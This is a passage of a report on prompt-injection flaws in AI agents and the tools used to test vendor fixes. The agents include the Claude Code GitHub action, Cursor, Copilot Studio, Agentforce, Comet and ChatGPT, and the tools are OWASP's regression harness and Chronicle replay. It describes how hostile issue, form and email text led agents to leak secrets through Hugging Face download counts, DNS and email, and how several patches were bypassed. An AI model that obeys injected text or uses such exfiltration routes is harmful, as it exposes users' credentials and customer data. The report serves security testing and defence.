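A new release of the action cannot change a workflow file a project has already copied, so Anthropic also had to make the open setting less dangerous. RyotaK's timeline for February to April lists "several rounds of remediation and follow-up bypasses". Anthropic turned off a public summary of each run and restricted what the agent could pass to a GitHub command. It also removed secrets from the environment of programs that Claude Code starts and made the action ignore text edited after the run was triggered.

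RyotaK says version 1.0.94 contains the fixes. Anthropic rated the flaws 7.8 out of 10 and paid $3,800, plus $1,000 for the bypasses. RyotaK, who has reported about 50 flaws that got around Claude Code's permission system, still advises against the open setting.

### Gaps in two of the repairs

Anthropic's protection for secrets covered Bash, the tool that runs shell commands, but not Read, the tool that opens files. Bash commands could run in a separate sandbox with an environment cleared of secrets. Read ran inside Claude Code's own process, where the secrets remained, and Microsoft found that Read could open a system file that exposed them.

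Microsoft reported this on 29 April, and Anthropic responded on 5 May with Claude Code 2.1.128, which blocks reads of several sensitive system files. The update did not move Read into the sandbox that Bash uses, so any other file or new tool that exposes the same secrets will need its own block.

Microsoft's researchers first had an AI model probe the action from outside for an hour, but it didn't find the gap. They found it after giving the model the action's code and directing its search. A test suite that only sends hostile issues to the action might have missed the gap too.

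The rule about late edits had a different weakness. It is meant to limit the agent to text as it stood when a trusted person started the run. According to a code change recorded in *Claude Code Action*, a copy of the project's repository, the software takes the trigger time from GitHub's event notice and excludes comments edited after that time.

For runs that start when someone adds a label, version 1.0.185 looked up the time in the issue's history instead. Jha reports in *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* that this lookup could pick a later event by a different person. Someone with permission to manage labels but not write code could therefore get new text into a run that a maintainer had already authorised. Jha's company, CodeAnt AI, reported the flaw on 5 August 2026. Anthropic rated it 7.5, and Jha knew of no confirmed fix by 24 August.

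This could be a regression, if label-triggered runs once used the time in GitHub's notice and a later change replaced it. It could also be a mistake made while extending the cutoff to a kind of run that had never had one. Jha traced the code of only one version, which isn't enough to tell which happened.

CodeAnt AI's test is close to an exact regression test that doesn't run the model. The researchers ran the release's own permission check and prompt-building code, using prepared responses in place of GitHub's. The later comment entered the prompt only when the cutoff moved, and three runs produced identical prompts. Jha recommends that Anthropic add regression tests for this case.

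### Three rounds and one CVE number

At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Elad Meged of Novee Security presented three flaws in the Claude Code action. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports that Meged found each one after Anthropic patched the one before.

The first flaw was in Claude Code's command filter. The filter ran 23 checks on each command but mishandled a Git option, which let an attacker run arbitrary code. Anthropic then removed the agent's access to Bash, but the secrets were still on the runner, and Meged extracted them with read commands that needed no approval.

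After another patch, Meged got data out through Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Claude Code's web-fetching tool was approved to fetch any page on the site, including pages that anyone can create. Hugging Face counts downloads publicly, so an attacker who controlled the agent's requests could use the counts to signal stolen data. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), dated 17 June, reproduces Anthropic's advisory for this flaw, and MITRE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) lists Claude Code 2.1.163 as the fixed version.

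The CVE number covers only the Hugging Face flaw. Witts gives no version numbers for the two earlier patches. Underhill (2026) reports in *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* that Anthropic issued several patches before assigning the number. Someone who looks up CVE-2026-54316 will therefore find only the last patch in the sequence.

Anthropic removed Bash, one means of reaching or sending the secrets, and Meged found another. "Patch and bypass" is a slightly misleading name for this, since neither account describes an input that got past the removal of Bash or a later change that restored it. The paths were parallel in a looser sense than in OpenClaw, because the Hugging Face route led out of the agent and not into the model.

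Anthropic had fixed a similar mistake ten months earlier. OSV's *Claude Code's Permissive Default Allowlist Enables Unauthorized File Read and Network Exfiltration* (2025) describes a list of approved commands broad enough to let file contents leave over the network. The 2026 flaw was an overly broad approval for a website. A regression test for the older flaw would have tried the old commands and passed. Searching outgoing traffic for a dummy secret might also have missed the new flaw, because download counts can carry information without the secret's text appearing in any request. A more reliable test would have checked whether an agent reading a stranger's issue could contact any page a stranger controls.

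The flaw's severity is also disputed. Intruder lists a score of 6.0 (medium) under CVSS 4.0 and 9.1 (critical) under CVSS 3.1. The higher score is based on serious damage to data as well as disclosure, but Anthropic's advisory describes only a leak.

Meged had tested each vendor's agent in the vendor's own repository with default settings, so no vendor could blame a customer's configuration. Google's Gemini CLI, a command-line coding agent, removed secrets from the environment of the programs it started, but those programs could still read them from the parent process. This resembles the gap Microsoft found in Claude Code. Google gave the flaw the maximum rating of 10 and redesigned how the agent decides what to trust when no user is present, even though this broke existing setups.

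In the workflow for OpenAI's Codex, one pass of the agent could write instructions into a file that a more privileged pass then trusted. OpenAI split its workflow into isolated jobs and documented the file as untrusted. Underhill warns that other organisations with similar workflows may still be vulnerable, since OpenAI made the fix in its own repository.

### Whether Cursor patched one flaw three times

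Hyrax's company blog post *AI Coding Agent RCEs Are Now a Pattern* (2026) argues that Cursor "has addressed the same underlying flaw three times this year". It cites CVE-2026-31854, CVE-2026-26268 and the two DuneSlide flaws, CVE-2026-50548 and CVE-2026-50549. The table adds two related flaws that Hyrax leaves out, from GCVE's *Cursor bypasses its allow list to execute arbitrary commands* (2025) and Debian's *CVE-2026-48124*.

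| CVE number | Made public | First fixed version | Protection that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-54131 | 1 August 2025 | 1.3 | List of commands that run without approval |
| CVE-2026-31854 | 11 March 2026 | 2.0 | List of commands that run without approval |
| CVE-2026-26268 | 13 February 2026 | 2.5 | Sandbox protection for Git's settings |
| CVE-2026-48124 | 2026 | 3.0.0 | Approval for commands in a project's settings file |
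| CVE-2026-50548 and CVE-2026-50549 | By August 2026 | Not given by Hyrax | Terminal sandbox |

The advisories didn't come out in the same order as the fixes. Cursor's makers fixed CVE-2026-31854 in version 2.0, but its advisory came out in March, a month after the one for a flaw fixed in 2.5. Wiz's *CVE-2026-31854* gives 1.4.5 as the latest version at the time of disclosure, which must refer to an earlier, private report. The fix was therefore already out when the March advisory appeared, and it may predate 2026.

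The flaws also have different causes. Tenable's *CVE-2026-31854* (2026) describes instructions on a website that the model might follow, combined with a way to bypass the command list. MITRE's *Cursor Affected by Arbitrary Code Execution via Prompt Injection and Whitelist Bypass* (2026) classifies this as command injection. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-26268* (2026), the Git flaw let an agent inside the sandbox write to Git's settings, and Git would later run commands from those settings outside the sandbox. Neither a perfect command list nor protected Git settings would have stopped both flaws.

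Hyrax reports that Cato AI Labs disclosed the two DuneSlide flaws, that both scored 9.8, and that injected text could escape the terminal sandbox without the user doing anything beyond opening a project. That makes DuneSlide more like the Git flaw than the command list. But it is harder to classify because Hyrax doesn't explain how the escape worked, and the two flaws could have unrelated causes.

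Hyrax is right that in each case prompt injection could lead to commands the user had not approved, but judging by the available descriptions, the causes differed. The article describes a typical sequence in which a configuration file changes and a safeguard then relaxes, but Tenable's description of CVE-2026-31854 mentions no such change.

Other pairs of flaws are more alike. CVE-2025-54131 and CVE-2026-31854 both concern the command list. CVE-2026-26268 and CVE-2026-48124 both concern settings files that an agent can write and another part of the system later applies. A developer who had generalized from the Git flaw would have looked for every file of that kind. None of the descriptions shows that an old fix stopped working, so these pairs are evidence of narrow fixes rather than regressions.

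In a reply that HiddenLayer (2025) published in November, Cursor's makers had already called the command list "best-effort, not a security boundary" and recommended the sandbox, then available only on macOS. The sandbox escapes are therefore more serious than another gap in the list, because they affected the protection that users were supposed to fall back on. The two should probably be tested differently. A test of the list can measure how often it fails, but a release should fail if any command leaves the sandbox without approval.

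### Bounties without advisories

Some fixes leave almost no public record. The security researcher Aonan Guan used prompt injection to obtain credentials from three agents that work with GitHub: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. All three vendors paid bounties, but none published an advisory or assigned a CVE number, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*.

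Anthropic received Guan's report in October 2025. It raised the flaw's severity rating from 9.3 to 9.4 after confirming that the attack could also steal GitHub tokens, and paid $100 in November. It then expanded the security section of its documentation. GitHub first called the Copilot report a "known issue" that it "could not reproduce", but paid $500 in March. The Next Web describes Google's payment as undisclosed, while *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* puts it at $1,337.

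Anthropic's position has some basis. It acknowledged in its documentation that Claude Code Security Review was "not hardened against prompt injection", and by default the feature is meant for trusted contributors' code. The CVE Program's exception for imperfect detection may also apply. But a company that rates a flaw 9.4 and changes its product in response has information users need, whatever it calls the flaw.

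The missing advisories matter most to projects that pin a version, meaning their workflows name an exact release and use it until someone edits the file. Pinning to an earlier saved state of the code would have protected a project if an attacker had altered Anthropic's action through the GitHub App flaw, because the project would not have picked up the change. But a pinned project doesn't receive fixes either, and without an advisory, its security scanner has nothing to match against the old version.

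OSV's *CVE-2026-47751* describes a flaw that could let the Claude Code action load agent settings from a stranger's pull request and run code. Version 1.0.74 fixes this by restoring those settings from the project's own branch before Claude Code starts. OSV's *GHSA-8q5r-mmjf-575q* (2026) notes that anyone using a general tag such as "v1" already had the fix. Tenable's *Anthropic Claude Code Action Runner Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes what appears to be the same flaw but lists 1.0.78 as the fixed version, so users pinned to 1.0.75 can't tell from these advisories whether they are still vulnerable.

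Tenable's timeline shows that this flaw nearly went without an advisory. An automated reviewer on HackerOne, the platform that handles Anthropic's bounties, closed the report in February as a configuration issue. Anthropic reopened it the same day after Tenable objected, and confirmed a fix on 24 March. Tenable checked the fix the next day, and it seemed to work. GitHub reviewed the advisory for its database 11 weeks later, on 10 June. Hyrax reports a longer gap for Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, with a fix on 3 April and a public advisory on 22 July.

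The action and Claude Code have separate version numbers, which is a further complication. trackr.live's *One GitHub Issue, Production Credentials* advises users to have at least version 1.0.94 of the action and 2.1.128 of Claude Code, since updating only one leaves part of the problem in place. According to the same post, neither the GitHub App flaw nor Microsoft's finding received a CVE number.

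Products that include Claude Code can also lack its latest fixes. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54316* records that OpenShift Dev Spaces, a development environment, includes version 2.1.138. That version has Anthropic's block on sensitive system files but not the Hugging Face fix, which Red Hat lists as deferred. Customers can look this up because the Hugging Face flaw has a CVE number under which Red Hat can report its status.

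## Copilot Studio and Agentforce: checking fixes that outsiders cannot see

A Claude Code user can look up which version fixed a flaw and check whether they have it, but hosted services rarely allow this. Microsoft Copilot Studio and Salesforce Agentforce, which companies use to build their own agents, run on the vendors' servers. The vendor fixes a flaw by changing the code, a filter or the model there, and customers get the change without installing anything and often without hearing about it. Outsiders have no public patch to read and no old release to compare with the new one, so usually they can only test the fix by repeating the original attack.

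Public vulnerability records are little help because their main fields are for version numbers. MITRE's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the official record for CVE-2026-21520, gives the affected version as a dash. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-4307 · Microsoft · Copilot Studio* (2026) still had no information about a fixed version on 18 April, three months after Microsoft's patch, so a reader could easily conclude that the flaw was still open.

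Microsoft's *Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* states that another Copilot flaw "requires no customer action to resolve". This avoids the problem of projects pinned to an old, vulnerable release, but customers also can't stay on a version they have tested. If Microsoft later weakened the fix, they would have no release notes or code that would reveal the change.

### What is known about Microsoft's January patch

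CVE-2026-21520 affected Copilot Studio agents that respond to forms in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for sharing documents and lists within a company. Capsule Security found the flaw and named it ShareLeak. According to VentureBeat's *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway* (2026), Copilot Studio added text from a form's comment field to the agent's system instructions without cleaning it. The mistake was in context assembly, as in the OpenClaw cases. In Capsule's test, a form entry led the agent to look up customer data and email it to an outside address.

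Capsule found the flaw on 24 November 2025. Microsoft confirmed it on 5 December, patched it on 15 January 2026 and published the CVE record a week later. Capsule called the decision to assign a CVE number to this kind of flaw "highly unusual". It published its findings on 15 April.

Claw Times then reported that Microsoft's patch "did not fully prevent data exfiltration". The VentureBeat article describes what happened during Capsule's testing, not a failure of the patch, though its headline can be read that way. In the testing, Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged the request as suspicious, but the agent sent the data anyway. A separate system that looks for confidential information leaving the company didn't react, because the agent had used Outlook, which it was allowed to do. CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) also describes data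 leaving after a warning, and adds that Microsoft made the fix internally.

Neither article reports a test after 15 January. VentureBeat's argument that patches alone can't eliminate prompt injection is about the whole class of flaws, and its one specific example of an attack that survived a patch is from Salesforce. So the public evidence shows that Microsoft changed something in January, but not whether the change worked or where Microsoft made it. The location matters because cleaning the form's text would protect one path into the agent, while blocking every request that the safety mechanisms flag could protect several.

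Outsiders can sometimes infer where a fix is. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes an earlier Copilot Studio flaw that Microsoft rated critical and fixed within two months. When the researchers retried their old prompts, they no longer worked. Microsoft hadn't explained the fix, but the researchers' tests indicated that it was mainly a classifier that filtered out the malicious text. If they were right, repeating the original wording was about the easiest test for the fix to pass. The researchers warned against assuming that Copilot Studio agents were now safe.

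VentureBeat advised companies to check for signs of a ShareLeak attack between 24 November and 15 January. That period starts when Capsule found the flaw, not when the flaw first appeared. Without a version history, a cautious company would have to check back to the day it connected an agent to a SharePoint form.

### Agentforce: one way in and three ways out

Agentforce agents work with the customer records that companies keep in Salesforce, such as contacts and sales in progress. Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature puts a form on a company's public website and copies each entry into those records. Anyone can fill in the form, and an agent may read the entry later when an employee asks about the new lead.

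Noma Security reported a flaw in this arrangement on 28 July 2025. Text in the form could lead the agent to send customer data out through a web address. The Hacker News (2025) gives the flaw's severity as 9.4 out of 10. Security Affairs' *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection* reports that Salesforce responded on 8 September by enforcing Trusted URLs, a list of the outside domains that agents may use. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* explains that customers' administrators had to add every domain their agents needed or risk disruption.

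Dataconomy reported that Noma's Alon Tron considered the patches effective but said Salesforce was still "working to actually fix the root cause". Salesforce had restricted where the agent could send the results, but the agent could still treat a form entry as an instruction.

In April 2026 Capsule described a second attack, PipeLeak, which also began with a lead form. This time the agent sent the records by email, which the Trusted URLs fix didn't stop. Capsule found no limit on how many records the agent would send, and the employee who had started it saw no sign that any had been sent. According to CSO Online, Salesforce acknowledged the injection but called the email route "configuration-specific", because customers could require a person to approve the agent's actions. Capsule's chief executive, Naor Paz, replied in VentureBeat that an agent whose every operation needs approval is "not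 really an agent".

After VentureBeat's article appeared, Salesforce said it had "remediated the specific scenario described", according to Claw Times. It also said that human confirmation was now on by default when agents send email. Customers cannot tell from the first statement whether Salesforce redesigned how agents read forms or only blocked Capsule's wording. The second describes a general change that customers can find in their own settings and test. However, it covers only email, and a company with older agents would need to check that the new default applies to them. Salesforce had issued no CVE number or advisory for PipeLeak when VentureBeat published, so customers had no vulnerability record to follow, as with the coding-agent bounties.

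Zenity reported a third attack, SalesBleed, to Salesforce in June. The attack evaded the Trusted URLs control by sending data out through DNS, the system that translates domain names into network addresses (Poireault, 2026, *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*). Salesforce fixed the flaw on 18 August, and Zenity published its findings on 24 September.

| Attack | Reported by | Way in | Way out | Salesforce's response |
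|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForcedLeak | Noma, July 2025 | Public lead form | Web address | Enforced a list of trusted domains |
| PipeLeak | Capsule, public in April 2026 | Public lead form | Email | Turned on human confirmation by default |
| SalesBleed | Zenity, June 2026 | Public lead form | DNS | Repaired the trusted-domain control |

SalesBleed was a bypass because it got past the trusted-domain control already in place. PipeLeak used a route the control had never covered, so it resembles a missed parallel path, like the Hugging Face route out of Claude Code. The form may have been exploitable even before ForcedLeak. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* includes a post about hijacking Salesforce's Einstein assistant by registering on a company's website. Salesforce said it had fixed that flaw on 11 July 2025, less than three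 weeks before Noma's report.

A customer who repeated the ForcedLeak attack in May 2026 would probably have seen it fail, and might have concluded that the form was safe a month before Zenity reported SalesBleed. A more informative test would check whether the agent acts on a harmless instruction in a form entry at all, without trying to send data out.

### Comet and ChatGPT: the same testers go back

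In the summer of 2025, the browser company Brave tested Comet several times. Comet is a competing browser from Perplexity with an assistant that can read pages and act on them. Chaikin and Sahib report in *Agentic Browser Security* that Comet gave page text to the model without separating it from the user's request, so a comment on a web page could direct the assistant.

Brave reported the flaw on 25 July, and Perplexity put in a first fix two days later. Brave retested on 28 July and found the fix incomplete. On 13 August it tested again and concluded that the flaw "appears to be patched". It published its findings a week later. Further tests then showed that Perplexity still hadn't fully stopped this kind of attack, and Brave reported the problem again.

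Perplexity's head of communications said "This vulnerability is fixed", according to PPC Land. Both companies could have been right if Perplexity meant the reported case and Brave meant any attack of the same kind. But Brave's timeline doesn't include the number of attempts or how the later tests differed from those of 13 August. The later tests may have used a variant the fix never covered, Perplexity may have changed the service in between, or the attack may have worked only some of the time. Brave's wording, that Perplexity "still" hadn't mitigated the attack, favours the variant explanation. If the browser had been open source, anyone could have compared the code from the two dates.

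Two months after the August fix, Brave found that instructions could also reach Comet through screenshots. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Willison quotes Brave's conclusion that the problem is "a systemic challenge facing the entire category of AI-powered browsers". Brave was developing its own agent, so it had a commercial reason to publicise a rival's flaws, but it also published the August result, which favoured Perplexity.

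Radware, a security company, had a similar experience with ChatGPT, which users can link to services such as Gmail through connectors. On 18 June 2025 Radware reported ShadowLeak, a flaw that let an email make ChatGPT's Deep Research agent send out private data. Paganini's *ShadowLeak* reproduces a timeline that dates the fix only to "early August", with the remark "No communication to us". OpenAI acknowledged the flaw on 3 September.

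Radware confirmed that the attack no longer worked, but told SecurityWeek that "a fairly large threat surface" remained. It announced ShadowLeak on 18 September and reported a new set of flaws eight days later. According to Radware's *ZombieAgent*, OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from altering web addresses, a technique earlier attacks had used to carry data out. Radware found a way to get data out without breaking that restriction. This was a bypass in the strict sense, and a regression test based on ShadowLeak could have kept passing.

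OpenAI fixed the new flaws on 16 December, 81 days after the first report. Particle.news' *Radware's 'ZombieAgent' Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions* describes a new rule that, with some exceptions, stops the agent from opening links from emails. It applies whether or not ChatGPT has altered the link, so it should cover more cases than the old rule.

### What a failed attack can show

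If a repeated attack succeeds, the service was vulnerable that day, at least with the tester's settings. A failed attack is harder to interpret. The vendor may have repaired the flaw, a filter may be blocking the original wording, the model may have changed, or the model may have happened not to follow the instruction that time. Vendors can also roll out changes gradually, so the tester's account may have a fix that other customers don't have yet.

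Testers can rule out some of these explanations. They should first confirm that the agent still reads the form or email and can carry out an ordinary request, because an attack will also fail if the vendor has switched off the feature. Rewording the attack text helps show whether the vendor repaired the flaw or only blocked a phrase. Testers also need to know how often the attack worked before the fix. Radware reported a 100% success rate for one version of its second attack, so even a few failures after the fix would be evidence that something had changed. But an attack that works once in 20 attempts will fail ten times in a row about 60% of the time even without a fix.

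Even a careful negative result covers only the cases tested and the days on which they were tested. The vendor can rerun a test after each change, but outsiders don't know when changes happen, so they have to test on a schedule. They also need to save the exact input, the settings, the dates and the number of attempts, because the next tester will have no version number to identify what was tested.

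The usual evidence for a regression is an unchanged input that worked, failed after the fix and later worked again. An outsider who sees this can't be sure of the cause, because the vendor might have removed the fix or switched to a model that was easier to mislead. None of the public reports on these four services describes such a sequence. The Comet case comes closest, but Brave didn't say that the original attack had started working again.

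The testers also have commercial interests. Capsule sells software that checks agents' actions, and it announced $7 million in funding on the day it disclosed ShareLeak and PipeLeak. Security companies have reason to emphasise what a patch fails to fix, so their statements that an attack has stopped working deserve more weight. Noma, Radware and Zenity all made such statements, and in each case somebody later found another way to attack the same product.

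### Closing a route or removing a capability

Most of these fixes closed one route by which data could leave. Paz considers an agent exploitable if it can read private data, takes in strangers' text and can send information out. Microsoft warns against much the same combination in coding agents. An agent that has another route out still meets all three conditions after such a fix. Removing a capability takes one of the conditions away, at least for a particular task.

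An Agentforce agent that handles new leads could, for example, have permission to read only the lead it is processing. A stranger's text might still mislead the agent, but the stranger could get back only what they had submitted. The drawback is that the agent couldn't check whether the lead's company was already a customer. VentureBeat observes that most agents in use meet all three conditions, because the combination makes them useful.

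Chaikin and Sahib ask why a browser needs to open someone's email account to summarise Reddit discussions. They recommend keeping the assistant's powerful functions separate from ordinary browsing, with as few permissions as possible. In *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, Sahib reports that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations in its browser, ChatGPT Atlas.

Removing an agent's ability to communicate externally is hard because many ordinary features contact outside servers. *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) discusses an agent that could email the user's own inbox without approval. Those emails could contain images from other websites, and loading the images could leak data.

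Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for office work, had a longer series of such problems. In June 2025, Microsoft patched EchoLeak, a prompt injection flaw in Copilot. In December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) described three more ways to extract data, found by Cato AI Labs, which also disclosed Cursor's DuneSlide flaws. Microsoft patched the three Copilot flaws on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026). Microsoft's documentation described a sandbox that blocked outgoing traffic, but the block failed. A vendor can therefore believe it has removed a capability when it has closed only the routes it knew about.

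Access to data may be easier to limit, because the system that stores the records can block a request regardless of the model's output. These limits still need separate tests. For example, OpenAI had tried to prevent ChatGPT from using connectors and its long-term memory in the same chat, but Radware found that the separation was incomplete.

Human confirmation falls between the two approaches, since the agent keeps the capability but a person decides whether to allow each use. Chaikin and Sahib recommend requiring confirmation immediately before an assistant sends any email. This protects users only if they can see the recipient and the contents, and if requests are rare enough that they read each one. Paz's objection is strongest for agents that send email all day and weaker for those that seldom write to anyone outside the company.

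Customers can also verify a removed capability more easily than a filter. VentureBeat advises companies to restrict Copilot Studio agents to sending email within the organisation. An administrator can set that restriction and then openly ask the agent to email a test account outside the company. If the message arrives, the restriction has failed. The test needs no injected text that the model might reject, so if the mail system blocks the message, the block probably reflects the restriction rather than the model's caution. If the model doesn't try to send the message, the administrator learns nothing about the restriction and has to trigger the action another way.

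## Turning a reported flaw into a repeatable test: the OWASP harness and Chronicle

A project that controls its own code can save the reported case as a test and run it on every later version, whereas a customer of a hosted agent can usually do little more than repeat the original attack. The project's developers first have to decide what input to give the agent, what to observe and what counts as a failure, which advisories often don't specify. For example, OpenClaw's wake hook flaw was a wrong trust label, and a test could check for it in the assembled prompt, the model's answer or the agent's actions.

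Two open-source tools turn a reported flaw into a repeatable test. One, from the software security foundation OWASP, sends a prepared case to a running agent and evaluates what the agent did. The other, Chronicle, runs repaired code against a recording of a failure.

### Scenario files and traces in the OWASP harness

OWASP's *Agent Security Regression Harness* is a Python program that turns known ways of abusing an agent into tests. A developer describes each test in a scenario, a short text file with eight required fields. Four fields give the test's name, title, category and severity. The other four give the agent to test, the input, the expected behaviour and the assertions, which are the rules for deciding the result.

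For the email assistant described earlier, the input would be the user's request for a summary and the caterer's email, which the scenario marks as untrusted. The expected behaviour would allow the tool that reads mail and forbid the one that sends it. The harness passes the input to the agent and receives a trace, which records the agent's messages, tool calls and other events. It then checks the trace against the assertions.

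OWASP lists four kinds of assertion that work so far:

- The agent called no forbidden tool and, if the scenario lists allowed tools, none outside that list.
- It sent nothing to a recipient outside an approved list.
- Certain strings, such as a dummy password, appear nowhere in the trace.
- The goal the agent reported matches the one in the scenario.

None of these depends on how the model words its summary, so they are practical as oracles. But they all rely on the trace, which comes from code on the agent's side of the connection. If that code leaves out a tool call made by a helper agent, the test can pass even though the message went out. The goal assertion is the weakest, because the agent reports its own goal and the harness only compares two strings. For a serious flaw, it would be safer to connect the agent to a dummy mail server and count the messages that arrive.

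The project includes two toy agents that show a scenario can fail as well as pass. One follows instructions in a retrieved document and calls the email tool, so the scenario fails, while the other treats the document as data and passes. A team can make the same comparison with the last vulnerable release and the first fixed one, and if the scenario passes on both, it isn't testing the flaw.

A scenario can end in a pass, a fail, an error or "not run". By default, the harness reports success to the build system even when an assertion fails. An option makes failures and errors stop the build, but "not run" still counts as success. One of the project's own example scenarios can end this way, because it includes a check for leaked secrets that the developers haven't written yet. A team should therefore treat "not run" as a failure in any scenario based on a known flaw.

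The harness can also check a saved trace without running an agent. This is a good way to test the assertions, but it provides no evidence about a new release because the trace came from an old one.

The project is at an early stage. OWASP classes it as an Incubator project, the published package is version 0.1.0, and the scenario format may still change. Adeyan's *From Single Files to Scenario Suites* describes a contribution that lets developers check a whole directory of scenarios for mistakes with one command. The command previously accepted only one file at a time, so a malformed scenario could go unnoticed. Running whole suites was still an open task. OWASP's documentation demonstrates the harness on small example agents and gives no figures for flaws caught in real products.

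### How Chronicle replays a failure

Rerunning an agent often fails to reproduce a problem, because the model may answer differently or the data it reads may have changed. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a way to save the model's bad decision and test new code against it.

AI Engineer's *Your Agent Failed in Prod. Good Luck Reproducing It* (2026), an account of their conference talk, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to sell $1,000 of stock. The model puts 1,000 in the field for the number of shares, and at $190 a share the agent sells $190,000 of stock. The broker's system accepts the order without an error. The developers then add a guard to the order tool that rejects such orders. If they tested the guard by running the agent again, the model might convert dollars to shares correctly, and the run would not show whether the guard works.

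Chronicle tests the guard in four steps:

1. **Record the run.** Developers mark the boundaries in their code, meaning the points where the agent calls the model, calls a tool or chooses its next step. Each time a run crosses a boundary, Chronicle removes secrets and saves the input, the output and details such as the model version. The stock example has three crossings: the model plans the order, the tool places it and the model writes a reply.
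2. **Choose what will run.** The developers select the crossings that should execute current code. Here they choose the order tool and the final reply.
3. **Serve the rest from the record.** Chronicle returns the saved plan without calling the model, so the repaired tool receives the same order for 1,000 shares.
4. **Check the result and the call counts.** An assertion confirms that the tool blocked the order. Chronicle also checks that the run crossed each recorded boundary as often as before. If new code adds a call or drops one, the replay stops with an error and the developers have to make a new recording.

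Chawla and Koul call this cut-point replay. The count check doesn't detect a change in the sequence of calls if the totals stay the same. It also misses any call the developers forgot to mark, which runs live. The order tool also runs live, with real effects, so a test of a destructive tool needs a sandbox.

The method suits prompt-handling fixes that limit the agent's actions. Suppose a recording contains the model's request to message the whole team about lunch. The test replays that request and checks that the software now refuses it. A developer could script the same request, but a recording preserves the exact parameters that caused the problem.

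### Six incidents and 192 damaged fixes

Chawla and Koul tested Chronicle on six recorded failures: the stock order, a refund based on an order number, a payment in the wrong currency, an email to too many people, a payout to a substituted account and the deletion of a production file. Each agent made one model call, one tool call and another model call, and the fix was always a guard in the tool.

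In all six cases, the test failed on the unguarded code, passed on the guarded code and passed after a harmless edit. Chawla and Koul also tried tests that served every step from the record, including the tool call. Those failed on all three versions, because the repaired tool never ran and the recorded unsafe result came back each time. A developer who tests a guard inside a tool by replacing the whole tool with a fake makes the same mistake.

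Complete replays of the recordings matched the originals in all 20 repetitions. The researchers acknowledge that this is weaker evidence than it appears. The benchmark replaces the model with a fixed script, so little could vary. The researchers also wrote the incidents, the guards and the assertions themselves. The results show that the mechanism works on simple cases, but not how often it would catch faults in a large agent with loops and retries.

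The researchers also checked whether the tests could detect changes to the guarded tools. They made 192 mutants, copies of the tools with one small change each, such as a different comparison or number. A test "kills" a mutant if the test's verdict changes. Cut-point tests killed 51 mutants, and the tests that served everything from the record killed none.

The total is low mainly because no test built from these recordings could have killed 110 of the 141 survivors. For example, if a guard blocks orders above 100 shares, a mutant might block orders of 100 or more. Both versions reject the recorded order for 1,000, so a test that replays it can't distinguish them. The other 31 survivors changed details that the assertions were deliberately written not to check, such as a status label. Excluding the 110, the tests killed 51 of 82 mutants (62%), and no survivor allowed the recorded unsafe action.

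So a recording protects against little beyond the failure it contains. Developers can extend it with altered copies, in this example one order exactly at the limit and others just above and below it. For a trust label, they would need a case from each source, since a test based on a wake hook will still pass if someone removes the label from scheduled jobs.

Mutants can also reveal weaknesses in a test suite. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) took ten popular open-source agents and mutated code that depends on the model's output. On average, the projects' own tests killed 33.6% of the mutants. About 38% of mutants survived because no test ran the altered code, and another 26% survived even though a test did run it.

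Kimi Code, a coding agent, had the highest score, at 70.9%. Its developers had written reusable helpers that produce realistic fake model responses, which makes unusual cases easier to test. OpenClaw scored 53.2%, well above the average, in version 2026.3.28, shortly before the long series of repairs to its "System:" events. The score doesn't contradict the advisories, because mutants alter existing code and can't represent a label that nobody wrote. In addition, Xiong and colleagues measured how agents handle the model's output, while most of the labels in those repairs belong on its input.

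### When the prompt changes but the recording doesn't

A replay returns the recorded model answer regardless of what the current code would have sent. When a fix changes the prompt, the replay can make a working fix appear to fail or an ineffective one appear to pass.

If the developers of the email assistant add a label to the caterer's email and replay the original failure, the recorded answer still contains the request to message the team, so the label appears to have done nothing. If they instead record a successful run after the fix and somebody deletes the label a year later, the replay returns the old, harmless summary and the test passes, although a live model might now follow the email's instructions. The call-count check also passes, because the counts are the same in both runs.

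Reenact, another open-source replay tool, closes part of this gap. It compares each request the current code would send with the recorded one and reports the differences field by field. It can then rerun only the changed cases on the real model. Reenact would report the deleted label. But if a provider updates the model behind an unchanged name, the requests would still match and the recording would still contain the old model's answer, so detecting the update requires a live test.

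### A label test for every event source

Developers can test labels without a recording by inspecting the assembled text. OpenClaw's repeated label failures suggest testing that every event from an untrusted source still has its untrusted label in the text the model reads. The test has to cover every source of events, including sources with no reported flaw.

The program first needs a single list of its event sources and their trust levels. Wake hooks and scheduled jobs that outsiders can trigger would be untrusted, while the user's own reminders would be trusted. For each source, the test creates a harmless event, such as "The parcel arrived at 14:05", sends it through the code that handles real events, and reads the resulting prompt before any model receives it.

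| Test case | Required result | A fault it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| An event from each untrusted source | The full sentence appears once, inside a section marked untrusted | A rewrite drops the label for scheduled jobs |
| A source with no trust level | The test fails and names the source | Someone adds calendar invitations without a label |
| The same event after saving and reloading the conversation | The label is still there | New code reads old messages but ignores their origin |
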